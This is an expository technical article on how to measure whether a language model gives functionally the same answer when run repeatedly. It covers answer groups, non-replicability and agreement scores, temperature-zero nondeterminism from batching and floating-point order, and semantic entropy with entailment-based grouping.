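# Measuring whether a language model gives functionally the same answer when it is run again

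## What it means for two runs to give the same answer

Large language models often return different text when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" three times and replies "Paris", then "It's Paris", then "London". All three replies are worded differently, but the first two are equally useful to someone who wants to know the capital, and the third is wrong. Anyone measuring how repeatable the model is has to ignore the difference in wording between the first two replies and count the third as a different answer.

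### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples a word, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A different draw early in a reply changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two replies that first differ by a single word can end up very different.

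Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature zero means always taking the most probable token, which in theory produces the same text every time.

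Hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, and many current models no longer offer that setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent repeated requests with the temperature set to zero to fourteen commercial deployments (a deployment is a model reached through a particular service). Eight rejected the setting. Four, all from Google, accept it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. The remaining two, both serving the older model claude-haiku-4-5, ran at zero.

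### What counts as a run

A run is one fresh execution of a model on a fixed input, with no memory of earlier executions. The definition also covers agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Asking a question again in the same chat does not produce a second run, because the first answer is now part of the input. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports eight runs of the model DeepSeek on the same prompt about the same scientific paper, each in a new context window (the text a model can process at once) to keep the runs independent.

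The "fixed input" has to include more than the question. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists the exact model snapshot, its settings, the user's prompt and any hidden instructions the provider adds. When these are all fixed, the model amounts to a probability distribution over every text it could produce, and each run is one draw from that distribution. The paper notes that researchers take for granted that the distribution doesn't change over time and that the draws are independent. The fixed input should probably also include the service used to reach the model. With the same version and settings, Suzuki saw claude-haiku-4-5 change its full output on 31 of 70 prompts through the Claude API, the developer's own interface, but on only 2 of 70 through Amazon Bedrock.

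### Functional equivalence and answer groups

Two outputs are functionally equivalent when they serve the stated purpose in the same way, whatever their wording. Equivalence is undefined without a stated purpose. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equivalent for a tourist but may not be for software that expects a single word.

For the purpose of conveying a meaning, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They require an equivalence relation, which is any relation with these properties:

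- It is reflexive: every output is equivalent to itself.
- It is symmetric: if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A.
- It is transitive: if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive sorts the possible outputs into sets, with every output in exactly one set. Mathematicians call these sets equivalence classes; "answer groups" is a plainer name. Kuhn and colleagues judge an output's meaning in the context of the question. The word "Paris" is not a claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

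Transitivity is the property most likely to fail. Suppose a model estimates a cost at 100, 104 and 108 on three runs, and an evaluator counts two estimates as the same when they are within 5 of each other. Then 100 matches 104, and 104 matches 108, but 100 does not match 108. The evaluator therefore can't sort the three estimates into groups so that two estimates share a group exactly when they match. Any rule that counts answers as the same when they are similar enough can have this problem, including rules that score the similarity of two paragraphs.

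### The comparison rule, the summary score and non-replicability

An evaluator who has collected several outputs must choose a comparison rule and a summary score. The comparison rule determines whether, or how far, two outputs are equivalent. For example, the evaluator might match the strings character by character, ask a second model whether each answer implies the other, or, if the outputs are programs, run both and compare what they return. The summary score is the formula that turns these comparisons into one number. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) write this as U = F(S), where S is a table of the comparison results for each pair of answers, F is the formula, and U is the resulting score. They say earlier researchers put nearly all their effort into F and borrowed the comparison rule from tools built for other tasks.

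The summary score that fits the question "would I get the same answer again?" most directly is non-replicability, the probability that two independent runs on the same input fall into different answer groups. Write p₁ for the probability that a run lands in the first group, p₂ for the second, and so on. Two independent runs both land in group k with probability pₖ × pₖ. Adding this up over all the groups gives the chance that the two runs agree, and what remains is the chance that they do not:

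D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Kuhn and colleagues give the three replies about France probabilities of 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" and 0.1 for "London". Grouping the replies by city gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, so D = 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18.

If a model answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1, two runs disagree with probability D = 0.18, because either run can be the one that names London (0.09 each way). D is zero when every run lands in one group, and with K equally likely groups it reaches 1 − 1/K, the maximum for K groups. D depends little on how the rare answers are spread. If the model named ten different wrong cities with probability 0.01 each, instead of London with 0.1, D would rise only from 0.18 to 0.189. Ecologists have long used the same quantity, called the Gini–Simpson index, for the chance that two animals picked at random belong to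 different species.

D does not require groups, because the probability that two runs fail to match is defined for any yes-or-no comparison rule. Suppose the cost estimates 100, 104 and 108 each come up a third of the time, and only 100 and 108 fail to match. Two runs then fail to match with probability 2/9, about 0.22. Putting 100 and 104 in one group and 108 in another would raise this to about 0.44, because 104 and 108 would count as different even though they are within the evaluator's tolerance.

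### One set of outputs, several scores

The value 0.18 depends on having grouped the replies by city. Other purposes group the same three replies differently.

| Purpose | Answer groups | D |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an exact record of the text | "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Tell a reader which city is the capital | Paris 0.9, London 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Feed a quiz program that accepts only the string "Paris" | accepted 0.5, rejected 0.5 | 0.50 |
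| Choose which continent to show on a map | Europe 1.0 | 0 |

The quiz program rejects both "It's Paris" and "London", so comparing outputs by their effect puts them in the same group even though they mean different things. Comparing by effect can also separate answers that mean the same thing, so it isn't just a looser version of comparing by meaning.

The same thing happens with real outputs. Suzuki's 70 prompts each contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement from US regulatory guidance. The model had to return a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a comment with its reasons, and quoted passages with the files they came from. Each deployment received each prompt five times within a day. The table shows, for some of the deployments, the number of prompts for which a given part of the output was not the same in all five runs.

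| Deployment | Label | Files cited | Passages cited | Exact quotations | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| gpt-6-astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 70 |
| claude-opus-5-5, Claude API | 11 | 11 | 23 | 37 | 70 |
| claude-haiku-5-5, Claude API | 13 | 32 | 42 | 44 | 70 |
| gpt-6-luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 17 | 25 | 30 | 70 |

claude-opus-5-5 was repeatable on none of the 70 prompts by full text and on 59 by conclusion. For an expert who looks up the cited passage before signing anything, the passages column is the relevant one, and by that measure the model was repeatable on 47. One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, claude-opus-5-5 cited precision studies with ten meters and answered Satisfied. In the next, it cited different studies in the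 same document, where the company had tested each meter with two replicates, and answered Not satisfied. The other three runs answered Cannot determine.

The estimate of D from those five runs is the share of pairs that disagree. Five runs make ten pairs. The three runs that answered Cannot determine form three agreeing pairs, and the other seven pairs disagree, so the estimate is 0.7. Putting the observed shares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into the formula gives 0.56, which is too low on average because the formula then also pairs each run with itself. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts pairs in the same way but uses the share that agree.

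The same model behaviour can also give different numbers depending on the summary score, even when the comparison rule is fixed. For claude-opus-5-5, the label changed on 11 of 70 prompts, or 16%. Suzuki also reports the probability that two runs of the same prompt differ in label, which averages 8% over the prompts. In the France example, D is 0.18, the largest group holds 0.9 of the probability, and ten runs would all agree only about 35% of the time.

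*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) measures agreement as the share of outputs that fall in the largest group of matching answers. The study ran each of 500 question-and-text pairs 50 times and grouped the outputs twice, first by exact string and then by whether a language model judged them equivalent. Outputs varied about 1% to 7% of the time by exact string, depending on the workload, and less than 1% by the model's judgment. The lower figure is reassuring to the extent that the judge is right, since a judge that too readily treats different answers as equivalent would also produce a low figure.

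### Rewording the prompt, and being right

Rerunning an identical prompt and rewording it are different tests. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, call the first repeatability and the second reproducibility, but Suzuki uses "reproducibility" for agreement across conditions such as different days or machines, with the wording unchanged. Rewording usually affects a model's answers more than rerunning does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on seven equivalent wordings of each question, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Sampling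 noise does not explain all of the effect of wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the models always took the most probable token, and rewording still changed whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of questions. Both papers compare whether answers are right, so two different wrong answers can count as agreement.

Non-replicability, by contrast, does not depend on which answer is right. If the probabilities in the France example are swapped, so that the model names London nine times in ten, D is still 0.18. A model can also be consistently wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier work that drew fifteen samples per question and found cases where all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. Dalla Pria and colleagues still want consistency measured before accuracy, because if a model's answers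 vary from run to run, an expert who grades one answer learns little about the next.

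## Multiple-choice questions asked ten times: matching text and matching answers

Multiple-choice questions make functional equivalence easy to judge, because two replies are equivalent if they pick the same option. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used them to test whether language models repeat their replies at temperature zero. They tested five models prominent at the time (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3) on eight tasks from two standard benchmarks, with 100 to 282 questions per task. Each model answered every question ten times with a fixed seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator). They ran the whole experiment both with and without a few solved examples in the prompt.

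### Two agreement rates

Atil and colleagues introduced two versions of a score they call the total agreement rate:

- TARr@N is the share of questions on which all N replies are identical as raw text.
- TARa@N is the share of questions on which all N extracted answers are the same. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as a match.

Neither score depends on whether the answer is right. The table gives some of the results for prompts with solved examples, in percent.

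| Model and task | TARa@10 | TARr@10 | Best possible accuracy | Median accuracy | Worst possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ruin names | 95.2 | 0.0 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o, college math | 50.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college math | 89.0 | 76.0 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college math | 7.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 31.5 | 3.0 |

In "ruin names", the model picks the edit that turns the name of a band or film into a joke. GPT-4o did not produce the same text all ten times for any of the 250 questions, but it picked the same option all ten times on 238 of them. On college math, it picked the same option all ten times on only half the questions. The text score is zero for both tasks, so it doesn't show that the answers were far more repeatable on "ruin names". GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most repeatable of the five models on college math, but it was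 usually wrong.

Newer systems can also make the same choice twice while returning different output. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested hosted models that return a choice and its probability, sending each of 50 requests twice. The model Jev 1.14 made the same choice in all 50 pairs, but the two responses were bit-for-bit identical in only 36% of them.

In the table, best possible accuracy is the share of questions that the model got right in at least one of the ten runs, and worst possible accuracy is the share it got right in all ten. On the 100 college math questions, GPT-4o was right every time on 44 and at least once on 88, so it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on another 44. Its TARa@10 was 50%, meaning that it gave the same answer all ten times on 50 questions. These must be the 44 it always got right plus 6 on which it repeated one wrong answer. On the remaining 6, it gave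 more than one answer, all wrong.

Mixtral's best possible accuracy of 75% and worst possible accuracy of 3% each combine results from all ten runs, and no single run scored either figure. Atil and colleagues at one point describe the 72-point gap as a difference between runs, but the accuracy of actual runs differed by up to about 15 points. The gap also widens as runs are added. A program that guesses at random among four options would score about 25% on each run, but after ten runs its best possible accuracy would be about 94% and its worst close to zero.

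### Extracting the answer

TARa@N depends on the program that finds the chosen option in the text. Atil and colleagues warn that their program has many hard-coded parts. One pair of their results also looks impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ruin names task, without solved examples, all ten texts matched on 97.2% of questions, but all ten answers matched on only 95.6%. Any fixed extraction program returns the same answer for identical texts, so answer agreement can't be lower than text agreement. Either the extraction was inconsistent or one of the numbers is wrong.

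Extraction can also make replies seem to agree when they don't. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) studied agents that label financial alerts "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". When the program found no valid label in a reply, it recorded "investigate", and the logs don't distinguish these cases from real answers. Two replies without a valid label would therefore have counted as a match. It would be safer to give failed extractions their own label and report how many there were.

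### Total agreement falls as the number of runs grows

Two independent runs agree with probability Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of answer k. By the same reasoning, the probability that N runs all agree is

A(N) = Σ pₖᴺ

The expected value of TARa@N is the average of A(N) over the questions. For a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, A(N) falls quickly:

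| Runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all agree | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The model is the same in every column, so total agreement rates at different N are not comparable. Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating D, which equals 1 − A(2) regardless of the number of runs.

Khatchadourian makes the same point about N, and the study's results show why it matters. GPT-OSS 20B and Claude Sonnet 4 each reached a unanimous decision on 84% of a set of data-repair cases, but GPT-OSS had eight runs per case and Sonnet had three. Five more runs per case could have lowered Sonnet's score but not raised it.

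The number of runs can change which of two models looks more repeatable. For example, model A might always give the same answer on 70% of questions and split evenly between two answers on the rest, while model B gives its usual answer with probability 0.95 on every question and one other answer the rest of the time. With two runs, B has the higher expected agreement (0.91 against 0.85), but with ten runs, A does (0.70 against 0.60). As the number of runs grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which a model never varies. A user may want to know that share, but it doesn't measure how likely the next answer is to match the last one.

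Other scores depend on N too. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) divides the number of distinct texts by the number of runs, and reports an average of 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.05 with 20 runs and 0.03 with 30, and Nicholson used both run counts.

### Nine out of ten, and the length of the reply

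Total agreement counts a nine-to-one split as a failure, just like a five-to-five split. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, instead call a question consistent if at least nine of ten runs pick the same option. A model that picks one option with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 would pass this test 74% of the time, compared with 35% for total agreement.

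The tests used temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so some of the variation is deliberate. At 0.3, small models (up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux. Three medium-sized models were consistent on 96% to 99%. The inconsistency barely showed in overall accuracy. Llama-3-8B scored about 59% in each of its ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but was consistent on only 53% of the questions. Over a large benchmark, the questions a model newly gets right from one repetition to the next roughly offset those it newly gets wrong.

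Mixtral-8x7B was consistent on 99% of questions at temperature 0.3 in the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, but Atil and colleagues got ten matching answers from it on only 7% of college math questions at temperature zero. The questions, the hardware and the agreement rule all differed, but much of the gap is probably due to the length of the replies. Pinhanez and colleagues asked for the letter first and, in most experiments, cut the reply off after three tokens, which leaves very little text in which two runs can diverge before the model names an option. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs went with lower agreement, in both the text and the answers.

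### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Language models compute the score for each token with many additions, so changing their order can slightly change the score.

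People often blame the many cores of a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most models), which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. The main cause, according to the article, is the batch, meaning the group of requests that a server processes together:

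1. The server groups each request with whatever other requests have arrived, so the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, because this is faster.
3. The additions happen in a different order, and the token scores change slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one ahead. The model then continues from a different text.

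Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show where two replies to the same question diverge. In one reply, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The model chose the more probable word each time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, so all 1,000 replies can go in one answer group for his birthplace, unless the borough matters.

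The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new kernels are slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

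Atil and colleagues had also suspected that the servers caused the variation. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were deterministic. The revised version of their study, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, emphasises models that users reach through a provider.

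### Causes other than batch size

Stored computation can also make outputs vary, as batch size does. Servers often save intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) processed requests one at a time to keep the batch size constant. Without reuse, every token and every reported probability repeated exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from its behaviour without reuse in 37% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. Restoring the saved results to the same state before each run made the outputs repeatable again, so these results are part of a run's "fixed input" even though they are not part of the request. In a separate test on school maths problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with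 no detectable net effect on accuracy.

Even the deterministic modes can fail to reproduce a model's token scores exactly. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference (running a trained model) deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator always produce the same token scores, to the last bit, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, in four configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test, including changes of batch size. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mismatch in the last bit of a score often leaves the text unchanged, so these tests are better evidence of what the modes guarantee than of how often users would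 notice a difference.

Changing the hardware can also change the output. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab still produce results that depend on the GPU type. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero, because finer rounding makes two tokens much less likely to swap ranks in probability.

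Deterministic inference may also be getting faster. *CoRun* (2026) argues that kernels need not be batch-invariant if the server pads its batches so that the calculations always have the same shape. It reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

### How much randomness is left

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each prompt 50 times in batches with other randomly chosen prompts, using four models and four types of GPU. The variation was noticeable only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. It was similar in size across all the models and GPUs, and it grew with batch size.

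The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains the pattern. If only two tokens are possible and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount δ, the probability p of one of them changes by about p(1 − p)δ. This change is about 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Small changes in the scores therefore hardly affect a model that is nearly certain of each token.

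Fu and colleagues conclude that models probably differ in repeatability because some are more often uncertain or write longer replies, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Longer replies give two runs more chances to diverge. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 at each token, the runs would differ 0.3% of the time after three tokens and 63% after 1,000.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the randomness that remains at temperature zero as a temperature. This is the setting at which an otherwise deterministic system would vary as much as the real one does at zero. They ran small models on their own machines at a range of temperatures, recorded the largest share of identical replies to each question, and found the temperature whose results were closest to those of each hosted model. Their estimates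 were 0.075 for gpt-4.1-nano, 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and zero for claude-sonnet-4.

These numbers are rough. The estimate for gpt-4.1-nano was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, and 0.075 is the average. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 means it gave 100 identical replies to each of 30 questions, but Messina and Scotta cut every reply off at 32 tokens. The Feynman replies, which only began to differ at token 103, would also have been identical at that length.

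Some newer models still vary at temperature zero. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade the same 15 pieces of work from a Thai bar exam three times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

### Is exact determinism worth having?

Thinking Machines Lab thinks engineers should treat this variation as a bug and fix it. If the same request can give different results, it's hard to track down an error or tell whether a software change had any effect. The lab also thinks the variation matters for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. One program generates the outputs and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. In the lab's experiment, performance collapsed partway through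 training when nobody corrected for this difference. Making the two programs calculate exactly the same probabilities prevented the collapse, but a standard statistical correction did too.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that a single fixed reply doesn't show that distribution. An evaluator who sees only the most probable reply will miss a dangerous one that comes up once in a hundred draws. Some methods for solving hard problems also need variation, because they sample many solutions and take a vote. Joshi and colleagues would rather keep the distribution of answers the same from one server or day to the next, and keep the meaning of the answers stable.

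They are right that a fixed output can mislead. Suppose a model's first token is its answer, and it gives option A a probability of 50.1% and option B 49.9%. A deterministic service that always takes the most probable token would answer A every time, so D would be zero, just as if the model had given A 99.9%.

But this objection is to always taking the most probable token, which exact arithmetic doesn't require. The deterministic mode that LMSYS describes accepts a seed with each request, and the same prompt and seed give the same reply even at temperatures above zero. An evaluator could run a question with 100 different seeds to see how the answers are distributed, and someone else with the same set-up could later reproduce all 100 replies. For researchers without such a mode, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average accuracy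 with error bars. They advise anyone who can do only a single run at temperature zero to use 32-bit numbers.

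## Short factual answers grouped by meaning

A program can compare multiple-choice replies by the chosen letter, but free-text replies to a factual question have no such letter. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this case. Their method sorts a model's answers into groups that share a meaning, then calculates how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the formula and tested it on more models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

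### Grouping by mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse does not hold. Two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other. The procedure is:

1. Run the model several times (usually ten) on the same question, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
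2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group. A second model, the judge, receives the question and both answers and labels the pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". It then labels the pair again with the answers swapped.
4. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.

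Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the judge, a language model much smaller than most of those they tested. To check its accuracy, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a short written instruction.

### Two ways to calculate the entropy

Write P(C) for the probability that an answer falls in group C. The semantic entropy is

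SE = − Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum runs over the groups. In the France example, the Paris group has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, so SE = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers would raise this to 0.943. Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one group, and ln K when K groups are equally likely.

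In practice nobody knows P(C), and Farquhar and colleagues give two ways to estimate it:

- **By sequence probability:** add up the probabilities that the model gave to the distinct texts in the group, then divide by the total for all the sampled texts.
- **By counts:** divide the number of answers in the group by the number of runs. They call this version discrete semantic entropy.

Suppose a model returns "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, and three runs return each answer once. Counting the answers in each group gives Paris 2/3 and London 1/3, for an entropy of 0.64. Weighting the answers by probability gives 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.325. The weighted version has to count each distinct text only once. If ten runs return "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, adding up the probabilities of all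 ten replies would shrink London's share to 2.4% and the entropy to 0.11.

The weighted version also needs token probabilities, which some services withhold, and it tends to give longer answers less weight than shorter ones with the same meaning. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens, which would give both answers 0.9, but they say this correction has little theoretical justification.

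The choice between the two versions seems to matter little. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that they gave almost the same distribution over groups on average. In 2023, however, Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula, which estimates the entropy by averaging −ln P(C) over the groups with equal weight for each. In the France example this gives 1.20 instead of 0.325, so values from the two papers are not on the same scale.

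Semantic entropy and non-replicability (D) are calculated from the same groups of answers, but they can rank models differently because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. Suppose one model gives each of two answers half the time, while another gives its usual answer 80% of the time and each of twenty others 1% of the time. The second model has higher entropy (1.10 against 0.69), but two of its runs are less likely to disagree (D is 0.36 against 0.50).

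### The original experiments

Semantic entropy was built to detect unreliable answers, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones. They were looking for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

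Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate wrong answers from right ones give 1.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA asks trivia questions without source text, and CoQA asks questions about a passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but worse on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, ten answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

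Farquhar and colleagues ran six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, with 400 test questions from each. They left out the source passages because the models would have made too few mistakes with them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the texts themselves. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687. All the models in both studies are now several generations old.

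One of the method's failures shows that the right grouping depends on what the reader needs to know. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in two others. Because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. All three answers are equivalent for a reader who wants only the year, but not for one who needs the exact day.

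### When matching is not transitive

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each group saves work, and it is safe if matching is transitive, as Farquhar and colleagues assume. Logical entailment is transitive, but the judge labels each pair separately, so its labels can be inconsistent. Suppose the judge wrongly separates 5% of pairs that mean the same thing, and its errors are independent. Given three answers with the same meaning, it will match exactly two of the three pairs about 14% of the time, which breaks transitivity.

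A lenient judge can break it without making any obvious mistake. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, instruct their judge to ignore differences in "wording or detail level". A judge with such an instruction might match "on 1 October 1998" (A) with "in October 1998" (B), and B with "in 1998" (C), but not A with C. The groups then depend on the order in which the answers arrive:

| Order of the answers | Groups | Entropy by counts |
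|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or A, C, B | {A, B} and {C} | 0.64 |
| C, B, A or C, A, B | {B, C} and {A} | 0.64 |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | {A, B, C} | 0 |

When B comes first, A and C both match it, and the program never compares A with C. The same three answers, with the same labels from the judge, can therefore be counted as perfect agreement or as a split, depending on their order.

Some researchers remove the dependence on order by using connected components. They compare every pair of answers, link those that match, and put all answers that are linked, directly or through others, into one group. A, B and C then always form one group, even though the judge labels A and C as not matching. Liao and colleagues use this method, as does *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about medical images.

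Connected components are also vulnerable to false matches. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, 25 pairs have one answer from each group. A single false match among these pairs merges the groups and cuts the entropy from 0.69 to zero. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly matching each pair, the groups merge about 40% of the time.

Liao and colleagues checked how much merging through chains matters in their own work, which compares different models' responses to the same images. A stricter grouping rule flagged 138 suspicious cases instead of 142, kept nine of the ten most suspicious, and detected deliberately biased models about as well. The merging seems to have affected mainly borderline cases there, though their score also depends on how far each model differs from the others.

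An evaluator who only wants D can avoid the problem by counting the pairs of answers that do not match instead of grouping the answers. For A, B and C, one pair in three does not match, whatever the order. In the example with ten answers, one false match would lower the estimate only from 0.56 to 0.53.

### How well automatic groups match human ones

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings of answers with a person's groupings. They built POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have several correct short answers, such as a request to name a continent. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the replies by meaning. The table gives results for the questions on which the person found more than one meaning. The embedding methods turn each reply into a list of numbers and link replies whose lists are within a chosen radius of each other.

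| Grouping method | Pairs on which it agreed with the person | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by a DeBERTa model | 85% | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 82% | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 66% | 0.27 |

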